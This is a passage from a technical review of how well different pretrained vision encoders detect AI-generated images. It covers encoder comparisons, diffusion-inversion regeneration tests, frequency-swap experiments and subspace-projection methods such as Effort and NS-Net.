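With 256 patches, encoders trained with and without captions are almost equally accurate. Replacing CLIP with the newer SigLIP 2, or DINOv2 with the newer DINOv3, raises accuracy by 11 to 12 points, while switching between the two kinds of training changes it by at most one point. The CLIP-style encoder has an advantage at higher resolution, where SigLIP 2 gains eight points and DINOv3 gains none.

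This explains much of the disagreement between studies. Cozzolino and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both gave DINOv3 224-pixel images, a resolution at which it does well against CLIP-style encoders of similar size. At higher resolution, the average for DINOv3 ViT-L combines opposite changes. Between 256 and 1,024 pixels, its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the training generator, rose from 76.2% to 79.5%, while its accuracy on Flux fell from 75.3% to 69.0%. The extra detail apparently helped the classifier recognise the training generator's images, but this gain did not transfer to Flux.

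SigLIP 2 may benefit from having a separate version for each resolution, whereas DINOv3 uses one set of weights for all of them. SigLIP 2 also has a variable-resolution version, NaFlex, which scored 82.4% at 512 pixels, compared with 86.7% for a fixed-resolution version of the same size. Training for a fixed resolution may therefore account for about four points of the seven-point gap. The remaining three could come from language supervision or any other difference between the encoders.

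Resolution can affect accuracy substantially even when supervision stays the same. The original CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 67.1% at 224 pixels and 77.5% at 336 pixels. According to Radford and colleagues, the 336-pixel version differs only in having one additional epoch of pretraining at that resolution. Part of the increase may come from a better-placed threshold, since the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about half as much as accuracy.

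The test set also favours high resolution. An inpainted region may cover only a small part of the picture and fill only a few patches once the picture is shrunk to 224 pixels. The other studies tested wholly generated images, in which every patch can contain evidence. Abdullah and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for inpainted and wholly generated images in their comparison of backbones, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

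Using only a summary vector may further disadvantage DINOv3. Huang and colleagues got 74.0% accuracy with its patch vectors and 70.5% with its CLS token. Abdullah and colleagues added a component that learns which patches to attend to, which raised SigLIP 2 from 86.5% to 90.3% and original CLIP from 77.5% to 83.3%. But they reported results with this component only for CLIP-style encoders, so the best readout for DINOv3 might reduce its deficit.

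### Sensitivity to small changes

In zero-shot detection, which uses no labelled training images, the gap can be much wider. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, add a little high-frequency noise $\delta$ to an image $x$ and compute

$$S(x) = \cos\bigl(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

where $f$ gives the features from one layer of a frozen encoder. They expect photographs to contain more varied fine detail, so the noise should change a photograph's features more than a generated image's. A high score therefore counts as evidence that an image is generated.

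On OpenFake, a collection of images from 34 generators, the method had an AUC of 0.881 with CLIP ViT-L/14, 0.680 with DINOv2 and 0.502, or chance, with DINOv3. The DINOv3 result is misleading because the model was ViT-S, which has less than a tenth of the weights of CLIP ViT-L. DINOv2 was the large version, which matches CLIP ViT-L in size, and its AUC was still 0.20 lower.

However, the method measures how an encoder reacts to noise, not how well its features separate real images from generated ones. Sonoda and Srinivasan suggest that DINO's training makes it insensitive to small local changes, which would suppress the reaction they measure. They also chose the layer separately for each encoder but appear to have set the strength and scale of the noise using CLIP.

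DINOv2 does much better on a similar test with different distortions. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions*, compare an image's features before and after the kinds of change DINOv2 saw in training, such as geometric distortion, colour changes and blur. They expect a photograph's features to stay stable because DINOv2 learned to ignore such changes in photographs, so they classify an image as real if the similarity is high. With DINOv2 ViT-L, this gave a mean AUC of 87.1% on nine generators, compared with 85.4% for the 2023 frozen-CLIP detector, which had the advantage of training on labelled images.

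The 87.1% and the 0.680 come from different benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable. Still, DINOv2 clearly contains usable information that the noise test does not detect. Ranking backbones with a single readout partly measures how well that readout suits each encoder.

The noise test also counts against the idea that CLIP's success comes from its deepest, most semantic layers. CLIP beats DINO by a wide margin on this test, but its best results came from layer 13 of 24. The deepest layers did worse than the middle ones, and the earliest gave results near chance. Sonoda and Srinivasan conclude that the useful evidence lies in intermediate features, which combine structure with some fine detail.

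### Two claims about frozen features

*SSAFE* compares unsupervised plots of the features and finds that multimodal encoders separate real from generated images much more clearly than the DINO family does. The plots control for content to some extent, because the photographs come from searches based on the prompts used to generate the images. But the paper shows DINOv3 ViT-L beside PE-Core ViT-G, which is larger and takes 448-pixel images as input. As with the plots of Chu and colleagues, visible clusters are also weak evidence, because a linear layer can still easily separate classes that overlap in a plot.

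Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. They compared several encoders with an identical readout and found that DINOv3 transferred better than the encoders trained with language. So they built their detector on DINOv3 ViT-L and trained it separately from the language model that explains its verdicts.

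Using the same readout removes one source of disagreement, but the encoders' pretraining data still differ. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also tuned DINOv3 with LoRA, so their final detector's mean AUC of 97.4% on 14 unseen generators does not measure the encoder's frozen features. They selected the best checkpoint on a separate set of real and generated images, which most of the other studies did not do.

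### Generated images in the pretraining data

If a CLIP-style encoder and a vision-only encoder saw very different numbers of generated images in pretraining, comparing them would partly measure that difference. This could distort the comparison in either direction.

Zhou and colleagues' count of web addresses does not measure how many generated images entered any particular encoder's training set. Measuring exposure directly would require searching the pretraining images, which is possible only if the developers have released them. Zhang and colleagues describe DINOv2, an older encoder, as trained solely on natural images, but that is hard to verify for a large collection from the web.

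Cozzolino and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing the encoders on images from generators that appeared later. DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 came out in mid-2025, PixelDiT in November 2025 and Scale-RAE in January 2026, so the encoders cannot have seen images from either generator. DINOv3 ViT-L had an AUC of 98.9% on PixelDiT and 99.9% on Scale-RAE, and MetaCLIP 2 had 96.8% and 99.5%.

The two generators also work differently from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the source of the generated training images. PixelDiT produces pixels directly, without the autoencoder that Stable Diffusion uses to convert between images and a compressed form. Scale-RAE replaces that autoencoder with one based on a pretrained vision model. A trace specific to Stable Diffusion's autoencoder therefore could not explain the results.

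The reply does not rule out broader exposure. An encoder trained on many images from earlier diffusion models might have learned their common properties and recognised them in images from newer models. But if familiarity with particular generators were the main cause, DINOv3 ViT-L should do best on older generators and worst on these two newer ones. Instead, its lowest scores are on Firefly and Stable Diffusion 3, which both appeared well before DINOv3.

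The DINOv3 encoders were all trained using the same collection of pretraining images, yet in the comparison by Cozzolino and colleagues, mean AUC rises from 89.6% for ViT-B to 98.8% for the largest model. Exposure alone cannot explain this improvement, although a larger encoder might learn more from the same images.

### What a matched comparison requires

The most important control is to pretrain both encoders on the same images, one with captions and the other without. Both would also need the same architecture, patch size and resolution, and similar amounts of training. Neither should learn from a larger teacher unless both do. This matters for DINOv3 because its smaller versions learned to reproduce the outputs of the seven-billion-weight model, so its ViT-L is not a typical encoder of that size.

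Using the last layer's summary vector for both encoders may favour one of them. It is better to choose the layer and vectors separately for each encoder, from the same number of options, using a validation generator that does not appear in the test. Both encoders should use the same detection data, which should be free of format bias. The results should include AUC for each generator, since an overall difference of three points can come entirely from two generators.

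None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions, because the pretraining images differ in every one. The ViT-L pairs with 256 patches from Abdullah and colleagues come closest. They match in size, input, readout and detection data, and show no clear benefit from language. The best evidence for a benefit is SigLIP 2's lead at higher resolution, but its pretraining also includes self-distillation, so the lead may not come from language supervision.

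The evidence rules out the strongest version of the claim, that a detector needs language-shaped semantics to generalise. It doesn't show whether captions help when everything else is equal. It also doesn't show whether orderly semantics help however an encoder learned them, because none of these studies measured how consistently its encoders represent content across domains.

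## Holding image content fixed while changing its origin

If a detector scores two images of the same scene differently, the difference cannot be due to the scene. Ordinary test sets rarely allow this comparison because their photographs and generated images show different things. Cozzolino and colleagues therefore made a generated copy of each test photograph by running a diffusion model part of the way backwards from the photograph and then forwards again. Guillaro and colleagues had used regenerated pairs to train detectors, but here the pairs are used only for testing.

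### Running a diffusion model backwards

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, it receives a mixture of a clean image $x_0$ and random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon$$

The noise level $\beta_t$ rises from 0 at the first timestep to almost 1 at the last, $T$, where almost nothing of the image remains. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and predicts the noise, $\hat\epsilon$. Stable Diffusion does this on latents, compressed versions of images that an autoencoder produces and can turn back into pixels.

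To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced a way of doing this, known as DDIM, that adds no new randomness along the way. Each step uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean image, then mixes the estimate with the same predicted noise at the next level, $\tau$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}, \qquad x_\tau = \sqrt{1-\beta_\tau}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{\beta_\tau}\,\hat\epsilon$$

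The same starting noise therefore always gives the same image. DDIM inversion applies the formula in reverse, with $\tau$ larger than $t$. It starts from a photograph and adds the noise the network predicts. This should produce a noisy latent from which ordinary generation recovers the photograph.

The return is only approximate. An exact step to a noisier point would need the network's prediction at that point, which the procedure has not reached yet, so it uses the prediction at the current point. Suppose one value in a latent is 1 and the network predicts noise of 0.5. Moving to a noise level of 0.36 gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the network again predicts 0.5 on the way back, the result is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 1, the original value. If it predicts 0.6, the result is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.925.

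These errors accumulate over many steps, and according to *Schedule Your Edit* (2024) they can remove content from the original image. Their size also depends on the guidance scale, which sets how strongly a caption steers the model. *Eta Inversion* (2024) describes the error as negligible at a scale of 1 but large at 7.5, a typical setting for generating images with Stable Diffusion.

### How the score changes with depth

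Cozzolino and colleagues took 1,000 photographs, each 512 by 512 pixels, from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. They inverted each one with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, using the photograph's caption, a guidance scale of 1 and at most 50 steps. They stopped the inversion at various depths $k$ and generated an image from each stopping point. A shallow inversion gives a copy almost identical to the photograph. At full depth, $k = T$, the copy keeps the general subject and style but can differ visibly in content.

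They measured each copy's similarity to its photograph with PSNR, which is based on the squared differences between pixels, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. Both measures stayed almost constant up to a depth of about $0.5T$ and then worsened. The detector's average score rose much earlier and passed 0.5 at a low depth. For one illustrated photograph, the score was already high at around $0.04T$, or two of the 50 steps, while the content stayed the same up to $0.6T$.

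Every copy also goes through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which leaves its own traces, but these explain little of the rise. When Cozzolino and colleagues passed photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any diffusion steps, a DINOv3 detector still correctly labelled 95.5% of them real, down from 97.9%.

So the detector can label an image generated even when the scene has not changed. However, the content is only approximately fixed. PSNR and LPIPS summarise similarity across the whole picture, and neither measures whether it still depicts the same things. A distorted face in the background or an illegible sign would hardly affect either score. The result is most convincing at shallow depths, where the model can redraw very little.

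### Errors in the round trip

Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio (2026) point out in *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* that DDIM inversion would be exact if its steps were infinitely small. The copy would then be identical to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the photograph, and a detector would have to give both the same score. Apart from the autoencoder's effect, any difference between a photograph and its copy therefore comes from errors in the round trip.

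Cozzolino and colleagues argue that the detector is probably not responding to artifacts of inversion, because its training data contained no regenerated images. It learned from images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated in the normal way, so the errors in the copies must resemble something in those images. This is a good argument that the experiment measures something relevant to detection, but the resemblance could be narrow. For example, the copies and the generated images might both be slightly smoother than photographs, but for different reasons.

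Repeating the experiment with 1,000 steps instead of 50 would help settle this. The round-trip errors should shrink, and if the score fell with them, the detector would be responding to the size of those errors and not simply to the use of a generator. Replacing Stable Diffusion would also help. The detectors were trained on images from version 1.4, and version 2.1 is closely related, so the copies don't show whether the same traces appear in images from very different generators.

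### Swapping frequencies

To find out where in the spectrum the evidence lies, Cozzolino and colleagues combined each photograph with its copy. Write $x$ for the photograph, $y$ for the copy and $L_c$ for a filter that keeps only spatial frequencies below a cutoff $c$. One kind of hybrid image is

$$h = L_c(x) + \bigl(y - L_c(y)\bigr)$$

The hybrid has the photograph's low frequencies and the copy's high ones. At a cutoff of zero it is the copy, and it becomes more like the photograph as the cutoff rises. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the opposite hybrid. Because the two images are nearly identical, combining them should create fewer artifacts than filtering a single image would.

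Cozzolino and colleagues ran the test with DINOv3, DINOv3 tuned with LoRA, and MetaCLIP 2. They made the copies with Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a depth of $0.4T$ and included only those that the detector already classified as generated. All three models responded mainly to low frequencies. Replacing the copy's frequencies between 0 and 0.05 with the photograph's was enough to change the decision from generated to real. When the copy's low frequencies replaced the photograph's instead, the score rose quickly as the cutoff increased, then levelled off at 0.25.

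Resizing probably explains where the curve levels off. The detectors shrink a 512-pixel image to 224 pixels, a width that can hold at most 112 cycles. If the cutoffs are in cycles per pixel, the usual unit, this limit corresponds to 112/512, or about 0.22. Little above that frequency reaches the detectors, so moving the cutoff beyond 0.25 could not have made much difference. The result at 0.05 is not affected, because that cutoff corresponds to about 26 cycles across the image, or patterns at least 20 pixels long, which easily survive the resizing.

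The result also depends on the frequencies at which the copies differ from the photographs. In the spectra that Cozzolino and colleagues show, the differences lie mainly at low frequencies. A detector equally sensitive to every frequency would therefore respond mostly to the low ones in this test. The swap shows which differences decide the score for these images, but it doesn't show that the encoders are insensitive to high-frequency traces when a generator leaves strong ones.

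### Do regenerated images vary less?

Cozzolino and colleagues suggest that the low-frequency traces appear because diffusion models do not reproduce the full variability of real images. To test this, they cut the latents of the regenerated images into small blocks, treated each block as a vector, and computed the covariance matrix of all the blocks from a given depth. The matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances along $D$ perpendicular directions. From these they calculated the effective dimensionality:

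$$\mathrm{ED} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j=1}^{D} p_j \ln p_j\Bigr), \qquad p_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Suppose four directions have a total variance of 10. If each has a variance of 2.5, every $p_j$ is 0.25 and the effective dimensionality is 4. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the exponent is about 0.94 and the effective dimensionality falls to about 2.6, because most of the variation now lies along one direction. Halving all four variances would not change the effective dimensionality, so the average variance has to be measured separately.

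Both quantities fell as the inversion went deeper, though effective dimensionality reached its minimum at around $0.75T$ and then partly recovered. Cozzolino and colleagues attribute the recovery to larger changes in content at those depths. They conclude that regeneration concentrates the content in fewer dominant directions.

Inversion may cause some of this loss. *There and Back Again* (2024) found that DDIM inversion pulls plain areas of an image towards the average and makes their latents less varied. Bourriez and colleagues found that the noise recovered by inversion occupies fewer dimensions than true Gaussian noise and retains low-frequency structure from the input. Images generated from this noise lacked texture. The effect may be weaker for photographs, because their experiments used microscopy images and sketches, whose inputs had much less fine detail than the desired outputs.

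To measure the effect of inversion, one could generate control images from true Gaussian noise, then invert and regenerate them in the same way as the photographs. These images already come from the generator, so any further loss of variability would be due to inversion and regeneration.

Even if generation reduces variability, the detector's score might not depend on that reduction. Cozzolino and colleagues measured variability in the generator's latents, not in the features the detector uses. The detector's score and the loss of variability both increase with depth over much of the range, but so would any two effects of regeneration. A more informative test would compare copies made at the same depth and check whether those that lost the most variability also received the highest scores.

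### Images made from the same caption

A looser way to match content is to describe a photograph in words and generate new images from the description. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) did this with 428 test photographs and four generators, which gave 1,712 pairs. The images in each pair show similar scenes but are not copies. The study is useful here because it used OpenAI's own CLIP, mainly a ViT-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images, with a linear probe on frozen features.

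Willi and colleagues described the differences within each image pair using 168 pairs of opposite phrases, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". Subtracting one phrase's text vector from the other's gives a direction in CLIP's feature space, and an image's position along that direction is its score for that quality. The generated images shifted towards clean framing and clean rendering of low light, and away from a documentary look and the texture of instant film, by between 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations of the differences within image pairs. The largest shift was towards a streaked background from a panning camera, which is hard to interpret and suggests that the phrases should not be taken too literally.

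A probe using only these 168 scores had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.921 for a probe using CLIP's full features. Much of the information about an image's origin is therefore available from qualities people can name, but this does not show that the full probe relies on them. Willi and colleagues describe their findings only as associations.

The probe trained on these diffusion images did not transfer to GANs. Its mean average precision was 0.42 on CNNSpot, an older test set of mostly GAN images, where random scores would give about 0.5. Many of the GAN images have low resolution and obvious flaws, so a detector that had learnt to associate a polished look with generation would rank them as real. The probe evidently learnt a cue that failed on another family of generators, even though it used CLIP's semantic space.

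Transfer in the opposite direction was hardly better, with a probe trained on 1,000 ProGAN images and 1,000 photographs reaching a mean average precision of 0.52 on the caption-matched set. Ojha and colleagues reported far better transfer from GANs to diffusion models, but they trained on 360 times as many images of each class and tested on older diffusion models. Together, the two results suggest that even the original observation about frozen CLIP depends on the data.

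### Human and AI-generated paintings

Human and generated images can differ so much in CLIP's features that the difference is visible without training a classifier. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, applied principal component analysis to a collection of human and generated paintings. This method finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most and does not use labels. The human paintings came from the National Gallery of Art in Washington, and 19 generators produced the others in historical styles. The two groups largely separated along the first two directions in the features of CLIP ViT-L/14, the same model as in the caption-matched study. A second collection, with paintings from WikiArt, gave a similar result.

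A linear probe learns features that vary widely first, so if the main directions reflect origin, the origin of these paintings is at least as easy to learn from CLIP's features as most differences in content. That would help a detector even if the semantic space did not constrain it.

Asperti then tried to predict each painting's position along the two directions from simpler image statistics. Colour explained little, since the two groups had similar palettes and converting the images to greyscale left most of the separation intact. Measures of brightness and contrast did somewhat better, with a reported $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of up to 0.36 for the first direction. However, the same table contains negative values, and Asperti calls the figures correlations in the text. If they are ordinary correlations, the best of these measures explains only about 13% of the variation.

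More elaborate image statistics explained more of the variance. Gradient histograms record the directions of edges in small regions of the image. Multiscale scattering applies filters that respond to edges and stripes of several sizes, then filters the responses again to capture how structures of different sizes occur together. The table gives $R^2$ for the best linear and nonlinear predictions.

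| Statistics | Prediction | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient histograms | Linear | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gradient histograms | Small neural network | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Multiscale scattering | Linear | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Multiscale scattering | Small neural network | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Generated paintings had stronger scattering responses at every scale. But even the best predictions leave about 40% of the variation along each direction unexplained.

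The main cue seems to be at an intermediate scale. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels and enlarging them again left most of the separation intact, while going down to 24 pixels removed much of it. A classifier trained on crops with a width 40% of the painting's shorter side was 94.3% accurate, compared with 51.6% when the width was 10%. Neither fine texture nor the composition of the whole picture can therefore be the main cue, which broadly agrees with the result of the frequency swap.

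However, these paintings are not matched pairs, so the separation might partly reflect differences in subject. It might also partly reflect the fact that the images of human works are photographs of physical objects, which contain the effects of canvas, varnish, lighting and a camera, while the generated works have only ever been digital files. Asperti tried to rule out file format by resaving every image as a PNG, which left the features unchanged. But PNG preserves pixels exactly, including any damage from earlier JPEG compression, so this check could not have revealed a compression bias.

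Asperti also found that barely visible changes to an image can move its CLIP features far along the main direction. But neural networks are often sensitive to small changes designed to affect them, so this does not establish that similarly subtle differences separate generated paintings from human ones.

### The signal and the semantic space

The regeneration experiment shows which signal a detector uses, but not whether an organised semantic space helped the classifier find or interpret that signal. The earlier example of walls and skies shows why. In that example, generated images have a detail level $d$ two points below that of photographs. The table compares the scores from a single threshold, $9 - d$, with those from the rule that corrects for content, $3 + 6k - d$, where $k$ here is 1 for walls and 0 for skies. Positive scores mean "generated".

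| Rule | Photographed wall | Regenerated wall | Photographed sky | Regenerated sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 - d$ | −1 | +1 | +5 | +7 |
| $3 + 6k - d$ | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Regeneration raises every score by 2 under both rules. Only the second rule uses content to interpret the trace, but comparing the two images in each pair cannot show this, because they have the same content and its effect cancels out.

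The claim also concerns detectors that the frequency swap did not test, since Chu and colleagues tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32, while the swap used DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2. The results from those last two encoders agreed, which suggests that reading low-frequency traces does not require captions in pretraining. The evidence on earlier CLIP detectors is less direct. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP features are largely independent of the low-level traces that conventional detectors use, but did not establish which features the detector does use.

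Patch shuffling makes it even less certain that Chu and colleagues' detector uses the same signal. In their preferred settings, they shuffled patches 14 or 16 pixels wide, which destroys any pattern longer than a patch. The frequencies that changed the decision in the swap correspond to patterns at least 20 pixels long, if the cutoff is in cycles per pixel. A detector trained on shuffled images could still learn from the average colour or brightness of patches, but not from how these vary across the scene. It may therefore generalise by using different evidence than the frozen detectors do. Running the frequency swap on CLIP before tuning, after ordinary tuning and after tuning with shuffled patches would show whether it does.

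### Are low-frequency traces non-semantic?

Cozzolino and colleagues call the traces non-semantic because the copies show the same scenes as the photographs. The frequency band alone does not support this description, since they acknowledge that content dominates the low frequencies. In their conclusion, they also attribute the decisions to "high-level scene inconsistencies", which is hard to reconcile with calling the traces non-semantic.

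The description is probably right for shallow inversions if semantics means the objects in a picture and their arrangement, but less clearly right if it also includes lighting, contrast and photographic style. Captions sometimes mention these, so training on captions can lead CLIP to represent them, and a copy with slightly flatter shading would show the same objects but look different. The caption-matched pairs suggest that some differences between photographs and generated images are of this kind. When Willi and colleagues moved the probe from CLIP's internal vector to the one that CLIP compares with text, AUC fell only from 0.921 to 0.893, so most of the usable information remained in the space that images share with captions.

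To test the semantic-regulariser claim, it is more useful to ask how the trace relates to the directions that carry content in the detector's features. Regenerated pairs would test for a common axis of authenticity more cleanly than a comparison of mean features, because each photograph $x_i$ has its own copy $y_i$. The differences $\phi(y_i) - \phi(x_i)$ would show whether the trace has roughly the same direction in every kind of scene. If the differences also lie mostly outside the semantic subspace, the encoder's representation of the trace could accurately be called "non-semantic". Cozzolino and colleagues report the detectors' scores for their pairs but not these differences, so neither property is known for DINOv3, MetaCLIP 2 or CLIP.

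## Removing or preserving the semantic directions

The most direct test of the semantic-regulariser claim is to remove or preserve the directions in a detector's features that carry semantic content. If CLIP's semantic space keeps a detector from learning shortcuts, removing these directions should lower accuracy on unfamiliar generators, and preserving them should raise it. Among recent detectors, Effort preserves CLIP's dominant directions, while NS-Net and Geometric Semantic Decoupling (GSD) suppress them. All three beat the baselines in their own papers.

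### Finding the directions and projecting them out

All three methods use singular value decomposition (SVD). To apply it to features, put the feature vectors of a set of reference images in the rows of a matrix $X$, after subtracting their mean, and factorise it:

$$X = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the feature space. The singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measure how widely the images spread along each direction. If $V_k$ holds the $k$ directions with the largest spread, then

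$$P = V_kV_k^\top, \qquad f_\lambda = f - \lambda Pf$$

where $Pf$ is the part of a feature vector $f$ that lies along those directions, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to remove. At $\lambda = 1$ nothing along them remains.

In a made-up example, a backbone outputs three numbers per image. After centring, two images of churches have the features (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −1), and two of bedrooms have (−3, −4, 1) and (−3, −4, −1). The largest singular value of the feature matrix is 10, along $v$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the next is 2, along (0, 0, 1). The direction $v$ separates churches from bedrooms, so it serves as a one-dimensional semantic subspace.

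A new photograph has the features $f$ = (5, 5, 2). Its component along $v$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so $Pf$ = (4.2, 5.6, 0), and full removal leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). If regenerating the photograph adds a trace of (1, 0, 1), full removal reduces that trace to (0.64, −0.48, 1). The trace's squared length falls by 18%, from 2 to 1.64, because the trace overlaps with the deleted content.

SVD finds the directions of widest variation, which may not describe content. In Asperti's collection of paintings, the two main directions of CLIP's features separated human works from generated ones, so deleting them would have removed the cue a detector needs. Using each content group's mean feature as a row of $X$ reduces this risk, provided the groups don't also differ in origin.

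Partial removal is also reversible, because for any $\lambda$ below 1 the content remains at a smaller scale and a trained layer can enlarge it again. Shrinking it mainly changes what a classifier learns first. In the earlier two-feature example, a feature's influence after one training step grew with the square of its spread, so $\lambda = 0.8$, which reduces content's spread to a fifth, would cut its early influence by a factor of 25.

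### Effort: protecting the dominant directions

In *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that an Xception network fitted the few kinds of fake in its training set within a few iterations, while its loss on real images remained about a hundred times higher. Its features then varied along only two principal components. They attribute poor generalisation to this collapse, and designed their method, Effort, to prevent it by keeping what CLIP learned in pretraining.

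Effort applies SVD to the weight matrices in CLIP's attention layers, not to its features. For each matrix, it freezes the components with the largest singular values and trains the rest. One penalty encourages the trained directions to stay perpendicular to the frozen ones, and another encourages the overall size of the weights to stay the same. The table compares the mean accuracy of Effort and LoRA, both trained on ProGAN images, on the 19 test sets of the 2023 frozen-CLIP study.

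| Trained components, or LoRA rank | LoRA | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 91.42% | 92.13% |
| 64 | 91.06% | 93.68% |
| 16 | 91.89% | 94.45% |
| 4 | 93.53% | 94.37% |
| 1 | 93.03% | 95.19% |

Effort scores higher than LoRA at every rank, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Full fine-tuning scored 86.22%. Rank-1 LoRA, which does nothing to protect the dominant directions, improves on that by 6.8 points, and Effort adds another 2.2. So about three quarters of Effort's advantage over full fine-tuning can be obtained just by changing the weights in a more limited way.

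The rank-1 result is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. This encoder has a width of 1,024, and in a space with that many dimensions only one direction is perpendicular to 1,023 others, apart from a change of sign. If both penalties held exactly, the single trained component would have to stay where it started and the layer could learn nothing. Since they are only penalties, Effort's best version must be learning by moving that component partly into the frozen directions.

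Zhiyuan Yan and colleagues measured preservation by counting the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in the features. For faces, the count was 160 in untuned CLIP, 159 after Effort, 137 after LoRA and 57 after full fine-tuning. For general images, the counts were 479, 316, 304 and 238. Among the tuned encoders, a higher count goes with higher accuracy. But on general images, Effort loses a third of the components and keeps only 12 more than LoRA. Untuned CLIP has the highest count, yet a linear probe on its features scored only 81.02%.

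We cannot tell from the number of components whether they describe content. The largest components of a weight matrix are the ones that amplify their inputs most, which does not necessarily make them semantic. A better test of Effort's explanation would be to train a randomly chosen component, or the largest one, while freezing all the others. If these versions generalised equally well, generalisation would depend on how many components were trained rather than which ones.

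Zhiyuan Yan and his co-authors also suggest that Effort lets a detector compare a generated dog only with real dogs, which is easier than comparing it with every real image. This is similar to Chu and colleagues' view that content provides context for interpreting other evidence.

### NS-Net: deleting what captions describe

*NS-Net* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team led by Jiazhen Yan, reaches the opposite conclusion about content. The team compared CLIP features of 1,000 photographs with those of 1,000 images from the generator SDXL. In a t-SNE plot, the two groups overlapped when SDXL was prompted with captions of the photographs and separated when the prompts were unrelated. The team infers that content hinders detection.

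The plots show that content can act as a shortcut when it differs between the classes, but not that a classifier fails when content matches. Willi and colleagues' linear probe on CLIP did well on pairs matched in much the same way.

NS-Net uses captions to find the semantic directions. A captioning model, BLIP, describes each image, and CLIP's text encoder turns the captions into vectors. NS-Net then removes from the image features their component in the span of those vectors. With training batches of 32 images, this removes at most 32 of the 768 directions. NS-Net also tunes CLIP with LoRA and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together features with the same label. It builds its input images from shuffled patches with the most and least complex texture.

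The ablation measures the effect of deletion with and without the patch selection and the contrastive loss. The detectors were trained on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. AIGIBench, a newer benchmark, includes recent generators such as FLUX and Imagen 3.

| Test set | Other two components | Without deletion | With deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGCDetectBenchmark | No | 81.2% | 85.3% |
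| AIGCDetectBenchmark | Yes | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| AIGIBench | No | 71.4% | 79.8% |
| AIGIBench | Yes | 80.4% | 87.0% |

Gains of four to eight points are weaker evidence against the semantic-regulariser claim than they seem, because the metric mostly measures accuracy on generated images. On AIGCDetectBenchmark, mean accuracy averages 18 numbers, only one of which is for real images. A detector that labelled every image as generated would score 94.4%, more than NS-Net does. Any change that pushes scores towards "generated" can therefore look like better generalisation.

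The same problem affects the comparison with Effort, which Jiazhen Yan and colleagues retrained on their data. NS-Net has higher mean accuracy, 93.2% to 87.8%, but its lead would shrink to about two points if real and generated images counted equally. Effort has slightly higher average precision, 99.7% to 99.2%. Effort, which protects CLIP's dominant weights, and NS-Net, which deletes its caption directions, therefore rank images almost equally well.

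They also added the deletion step to the frozen-CLIP detector of 2023. Of the experiments here, this comes closest to testing CLIP's original semantic space. The share of generated images the detector caught, averaged over eight diffusion models, rose from 66.8% to 80.7%. On ADM it rose from 12.7% to 59.5%, while on GLIDE it fell slightly. They don't report the modified detector's accuracy on real images, so part of the increase may again come from a shift in the scores.

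To check how much content they had deleted, they asked CLIP to name the objects in ImageNet photographs by comparing images with category names. Accuracy fell from 72.04% to 15.36%, still well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. The test also favours the deletion method, because it relies on matching images to text and the method targets the directions that text uses. A classifier trained afresh on the remaining features might recognise many more objects.

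In another comparison, which kept the rest of NS-Net in place, replacing plain centre crops with patch-shuffled ones lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on AIGCDetectBenchmark and raised it by 1.0 point on AIGIBench. Shuffling may add little once another step has suppressed content, which fits the idea that shuffling works by removing a shortcut.

### The evidence for semantic fallback

Shuai and colleagues attribute failures to semantic fallback, in which a fine-tuned detector relies on content information inherited from pre-training when forgery traces are weak. Most of their evidence concerns manipulated faces, where the content is a person's identity. They trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated face videos, and tested on two other collections, Celeb-DF v2 and DFDC.

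Their identity similarity gap measures how strongly the features group by person. For features $f_i$ and $f_j$ of images showing the people $y_i$ and $y_j$, it is

$$\Delta S = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(f_i,f_j)\mid y_i=y_j\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(f_i,f_j)\mid y_i\neq y_j\right]$$

For example, if images of the same person have an average similarity of 0.8 and images of different people have an average of 0.5, the gap is 0.3. The table gives the gap in CLIP's final layer.

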